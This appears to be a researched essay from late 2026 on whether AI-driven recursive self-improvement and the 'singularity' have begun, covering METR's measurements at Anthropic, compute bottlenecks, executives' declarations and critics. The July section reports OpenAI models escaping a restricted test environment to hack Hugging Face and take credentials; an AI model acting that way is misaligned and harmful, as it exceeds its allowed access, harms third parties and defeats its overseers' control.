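In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A 26 per cent share would have made research about 1.35 times as fast if Claude had done its part instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace. The actual speedup could be larger because people also use Claude in the work they lead.

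Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's attempt to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including scores for three unreleased models. They concluded that by October 2026 the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Their best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. They thought other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it.

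Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80 per cent figure, saying the evidence would help competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR ruled out extra computing as the source. Outsiders cannot resolve this disagreement without access to the redacted pages.

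METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that does not depend on Anthropic's records. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with only one task, and models do best on tasks of this kind because a clock can measure success.

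METR's data show the speed of AI progress doubling once, in about October 2025, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart steeper. That is not yet an explosion. In a runaway feedback loop, the line would keep getting steeper as each generation of models sped up work on the next. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One change in slope is weak evidence for that, though he is right that progress sped up more than several well-informed forecasters had expected.

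### Would computing power limit the loop?

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If a company added a million automated researchers but no chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. If experiments take up half the time a project needs, making all the other work instant would only double the project's speed. However, better researchers waste fewer experiments, learn more from small ones, and find algorithms that reduce the computing power every later experiment needs.

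The dispute depends on the elasticity of substitution, as did Nordhaus's model of the whole economy. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, researchers could readily replace computing, which would allow an explosion. In another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, researchers could hardly replace it. The same data can support either side, depending on whether small experiments are a good guide to large systems.

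In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) isolates the value of choosing experiments well by simulating agents whose intelligence affects which idea they test next but not how long the test takes. However hard the problem, a perfect chooser is at most ten times as fast as an agent that makes the best choice a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even the perfect chooser needed about 95 times as long to finish. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, but a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks is more like a laboratory experiment than a quick calculation.

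According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Anthropic's supply of chips also grew throughout the period METR studied, so the findings can't show how fast the models would have improved with a fixed supply.

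## Technology leaders who say the singularity has begun

Several technology leaders had announced that the singularity was under way before METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic. Kahn (2026) collected most of their statements for *Fortune* in *Welcome to the singularity*. The leaders used "singularity" to mean quite different things.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | What the speaker pointed to |
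|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | AI helps researchers build better AI |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI | "We have entered the singularity" | No definition |
| February 2026 | Patrick Collison, Stripe | The first quarter of 2026 "will be looked back upon as the first quarter of the Singularity" | Later, a jump in the number of new firms |
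| July 2026 | Altman | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | An exponential curve with no single tipping point |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science |
| November 2026 | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Superintelligence, and safer driving software |

### Altman's gentle version

Altman based his claim in *The Gentle Singularity* on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI. Scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive. He called this loop "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but conceded that it differed from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He correctly expected 2026 to bring systems that could find new insights. Fortune (2025) reported a heated social media argument about the essay and said that new research might support him.

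Much of the essay is about how ordinary all this will feel. Altman expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He described technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is a fair description of an exponential curve, which has no point where it suddenly takes off, but it fits badly with his opening image of a black hole's event horizon, because an exponential curve has no point of no return either. Altman also asked for a public debate about what limits AI should have, which makes sense only if people can still choose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Thanks For the Memos*, thanked him for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default outcome was bad.

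### Stripe's first of January

Patrick Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe with his brother John, first offered a guess about how the start of the singularity would look in hindsight. TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026) dates the remark to 24 February, and Rational Optimist Society's *Has the singularity begun?* quotes it in full. In late April, he told an audience in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* that the company had opened its conference by proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity". In its August letter to investors, Stripe (2026) said it had "decided" that the singularity began on 1 January and had been working on that basis.

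The letter called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and distanced itself from "millenarian forecasts". Its evidence was a sharp rise in new firms. Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through its Atlas service had more than doubled, that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year, and that the median new customer was earning 50 per cent more than its counterpart in 2025. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data, which found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 but hardly any change in the formation of larger ones. AI may well have made it easier to run a business alone, which would be an important change in how people work but very different from anything Vinge or Good described.

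Stripe's founders also like to imagine a "quadrillion-dollar" world economy, about ten times the size of today's. With ordinary growth of 3 per cent a year, the economy would reach that size in 78 years. Gizmodo mocked their letter for offering only one meaningful piece of evidence, and FT Alphaville recalled a time when people would have thought a chief executive who talked this way needed a priest and a doctor.

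### July: a podcast and a break-in

Altman made his second declaration in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he had been waiting for it his whole life. ABC News took him to mean that AI had reached the threshold at which it can improve itself. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports his view that AI had advanced along an exponential curve without a single defining moment. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) cautioned that he had not announced a machine that could improve itself endlessly, and that current models still depended on people for their goals, computers and training methods.

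The timing made Altman's remark sound more ominous. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models, looking for answers to a test, had broken out of a restricted test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Gameblog, the models reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he was deeply concerned about the break-in and called it a wake-up call.

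In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus called the break-in a drill because people at OpenAI had launched the test and had left off the usual safeguards. He is right that the models did not escape all human control. But nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and a drill is not supposed to reach another company's systems.

Marcus also complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", and noted that Musk had been making such claims since 2017. He preferred the wording of Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, who had said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

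Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as essentially made up, according to Gameblog. He had just told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense".

### The autumn statements

In September the debate turned to whether to slow AI development. Mint's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang rejects ‘AI will end the world’ claim* describes the sequence of events. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed with him.

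In *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Hong (2026) reports that Huang suspected people who warned of an AI doomsday of having other motives, and that he put the chance of one at zero. At a conference that Long Yue (龙玥) covered for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, Huang described self-improvement as a set of sensible engineering methods and pointed out that companies test their products before releasing them. Such testing is weak reassurance after the July incident, which happened during a test and involved an unreleased model.

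At the same conference, Huang agreed that artificial general intelligence had arrived. He said that a self-driving car doesn't have to make him an omelette and is already superintelligent within its narrow task. In November, according to a news item reposted in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), Musk greeted a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software with the words "Welcome to the singularity". Both men were impressed by driving software, but they reached opposite conclusions about the singularity, largely because they used the word differently.

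Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most substantial statement in a lecture on 17 October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* quotes him as saying that the year had brought "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun. He expected better AI to speed up discoveries, which would in turn produce better AI. In an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, American output would rise from $30.8 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. Clark admitted that the figure "sounds very outlandish", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026).

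It works out at a little over 9 per cent growth a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is less than half the rate Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity. Investors don't seem to expect even that. Fortune (2026) describes the economist Basil Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to interest rates after inflation. Growth near 10 per cent would therefore mean real rates near 10 per cent. Real rates have climbed three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but remain far below that level. Bond investors can be wrong, and rates would not reveal a feedback loop that had started inside a laboratory but not yet reached the wider economy.

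### Good's machine: partly here

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be far better than every person at every intellectual activity. Epoch AI's trial of six models showed in November that no such machine exists. In July, Marcus counted at most two successes on a list of ten things that such a machine should be able to do. He wrote before the autumn's results in mathematics, but mathematics is only one of the activities Good meant.

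The other half of Good's idea, machines that design better machines, has come closer. Anthropic estimates that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research, with people supervising. Good's chain reaction requires machines to do this work without people, which Clark does not think they can do yet. In May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would train a more powerful successor with no human involved, and a 30 per cent chance for 2027. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that by October he considered 2027 the most likely date. A few days later he told the IMF audience that the singularity was here.

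He moved the date partly because of a test called TasteVal, which measures how well a model chooses experiments. Its designers gave models eight problems in AI development. Each model proposed experiments, a separate program ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human benchmark, drawn from the best attempts of 24 specialists, with less than half the computing. This kind of efficiency had been doubling every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results was still doubling about every 15 months. The test did not require models to decide which problems were worth solving or to train a new AI.

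Nat Friedman, an investor who now works on AI at Meta, had told the Collisons in April that people at every laboratory still had to make decisions, hold meetings and sleep, and that the main project everywhere was to take them out of the loop. He called this "the slow part of the singularity". By Good's test, the loop is partly closed, but the machine it is supposed to produce does not exist.

### Vinge's horizon and Kurzweil's merger

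Clark used the weak form of Vinge's test when, according to Kahn, he quoted Vinge as describing a time when AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up. This has arguably happened in mathematics. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. Other sciences, where researchers have to wait for experiments, have changed much less.

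The strong form of the singularity claim is that existing models of the future become useless, and this has not happened. Stripe's leaders wrote that the world was becoming harder to predict, but in the same letter they announced their largest acquisition ever, which only makes sense if they can predict something. Clark offered a scenario for output in 2030, and Altman wrote about 2035. The effects of AI are hard to foresee, as shown by the failed forecasts Huang likes to list, such as the one that AI would replace radiologists within five years. But the effects of earlier technologies were also hard to foresee, and forecasters who extended the trend in AI's time horizon have mostly been wrong by only months.

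Kurzweil's singularity, which he predicted for 2045, requires people to merge with their machines. Brain implants are still experimental, mostly for people with severe paralysis, and the blood-cell-sized robots he expected in the brain by about 2030 do not exist. Musk and Altman have both talked about an eventual merger, and Altman wrote that it "happens slowly".

Kurzweil's test has not been met, with nineteen years to go. The nearest thing so far is probably an experience Friedman described in April. He had connected an AI agent to his blood tests, the cameras in his house and his car. The agent concluded that he was dehydrated, ordered him to the kitchen and sent him a picture of himself drinking a bottle of water. A few days later it redirected his Tesla to a shop that sold magnesium. He had handed over a surprising number of small decisions without any change to his brain, and he warned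 that such agents were still easy to hijack.

### Inevitability and the race

The declarations may affect what companies and governments do, whether or not they are true. Fisher and Severini divide people who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, which considers the change inevitable, and a weak camp, which considers it likely. Altman belongs to the strong camp because he called technological progress "unstoppable" in a 2021 essay. Fisher and Severini argue that technical expertise cannot settle the disagreement between these camps and the sceptics, because it rests on beliefs about history: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and what shape progress takes over the long run.

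Fisher and Severini warn that the strong view, like Vinge's argument from competition, makes restraint look pointless and leaves only the question of who gets there first. They propose adding a "competition explosion" to the two mechanisms that the philosopher David Chalmers identified in singularity thinking, an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion. Saying that the singularity has already begun increases this competitive pressure, because it implies that there is nothing left to prevent. Stripe's first stated aim for the new era was to speed up the spread of AI. Altman told his podcast host that he would fight rivals who wanted a single model to be "the machine god".

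In September, Amodei wanted to slow down because he believed that self-improvement was starting, and Altman and Musk, who had both announced the singularity, agreed with him. This complicates the argument, because believing that the process has begun can evidently be a reason for restraint. Agreeing required little of them, though. Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which is useful but does not by itself slow anyone down, and a company that slows down alone still loses ground to the others.

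Fisher and Severini's January 2025 claim that the dispute is mainly philosophical is also weaker now, because METR, working inside Anthropic, has directly measured whether AI speeds up AI research, though the measurement is partly redacted.

### Salvation, ideology and sales

Several scholars interpret the singularity as a religious idea expressed in technical language. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and science, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil had reproduced the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a flawed world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new bodies to live in it. He also thought such promises helped win public support and money for research.

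Megan O'Gieblyn studied at a Bible college and lost her faith before she discovered Kurzweil, whose promises of resurrection and eternal life she found very familiar. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) she traces similar ideas to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who expected human minds to converge in a final state he called the Omega Point. Fisher and Severini think there may be a direct historical link.

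Kurzweil's statements lend themselves to a religious reading. He has called the singularity humanity's "destiny", and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." This reading fits Stripe much less well. Stripe cites incorporation statistics as evidence and doesn't promise eternal life, so it is not obviously preaching, even if it has borrowed the vocabulary.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres consider these ideas a political ideology. In a 2024 paper they grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the wish to perfect humanity survived and now motivates the race to build general AI. The personal connections between the movements are real, as the membership of the Extropians' mailing list shows.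 But the label covers people with opposite aims, such as Kurzweil, who welcomes superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants to ban it.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this ancestry. They say engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything. This challenges Huang's faith in testing before release.

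Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, extends the criticism to the colonisation of Mars and the conquest of death in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation, which reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, promises endless growth and offers believers an escape from ordinary limits, including moral ones. The ideology also benefits the businesses of the billionaires who hold it. Becker is most convincing on physical limits, since Mars is a terrible place to live and no economy can grow exponentially forever. His doubts about AI are less convincing now than when he wrote, because the systems have improved a great deal since then.

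These claims can also be read as commercial. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke in July, and Gameblog notes that critics accused him of marketing. Stripe told investors in its letter that remaining private was an advantage in "the vicissitudes of the singularity", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this to mean that a share sale was on indefinite hold. Stripe was buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models, for more than $8 billion, according to Axios. OpenRouter's traffic had been growing by 9 per cent a week, which would be about an 88-fold increase over a year if it could continue. Investors who believe that a new era began in January will find such a price easier to accept.

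Outside corporate leadership, the Rational Optimist Society publishes a newsletter with charts of AI, solar power and rocket launches, each showing a long flat line followed by a "whoosh". It tells readers they are "living in the whoosh", the same idea as Kurzweil's knee of the curve. Next to the chart of computing power, the society advises them to "invest accordingly".

### What the critics can't settle this way

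None of these readings shows that the forecast is false. People prayed for miraculous cures for thousands of years, and antibiotics still worked. A forecast's resemblance to religion is a good reason to ask whether someone believes it because it is comforting. But when Armstrong and Sotala checked whether forecasters tended to predict human-level AI near the end of their own lives, they found very little sign of it.

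A speaker's financial interest doesn't refute their claim either, because nearly everyone in the argument has one. Huang suspects that the people giving warnings have ulterior motives, but he sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown.

The commercial reading also does not easily explain why so many insiders have warned against their own products. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks some of the chief executives among them want regulation that would keep out new competitors. That explanation works less well for Coxon, who had left both companies, or for the roughly 1,337 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other laboratories who, Clark reports in his newsletter, signed a statement asking the American government to help pace AI progress. Many of these employees presumably own shares in their employers and would be poorer if they got what they asked for.
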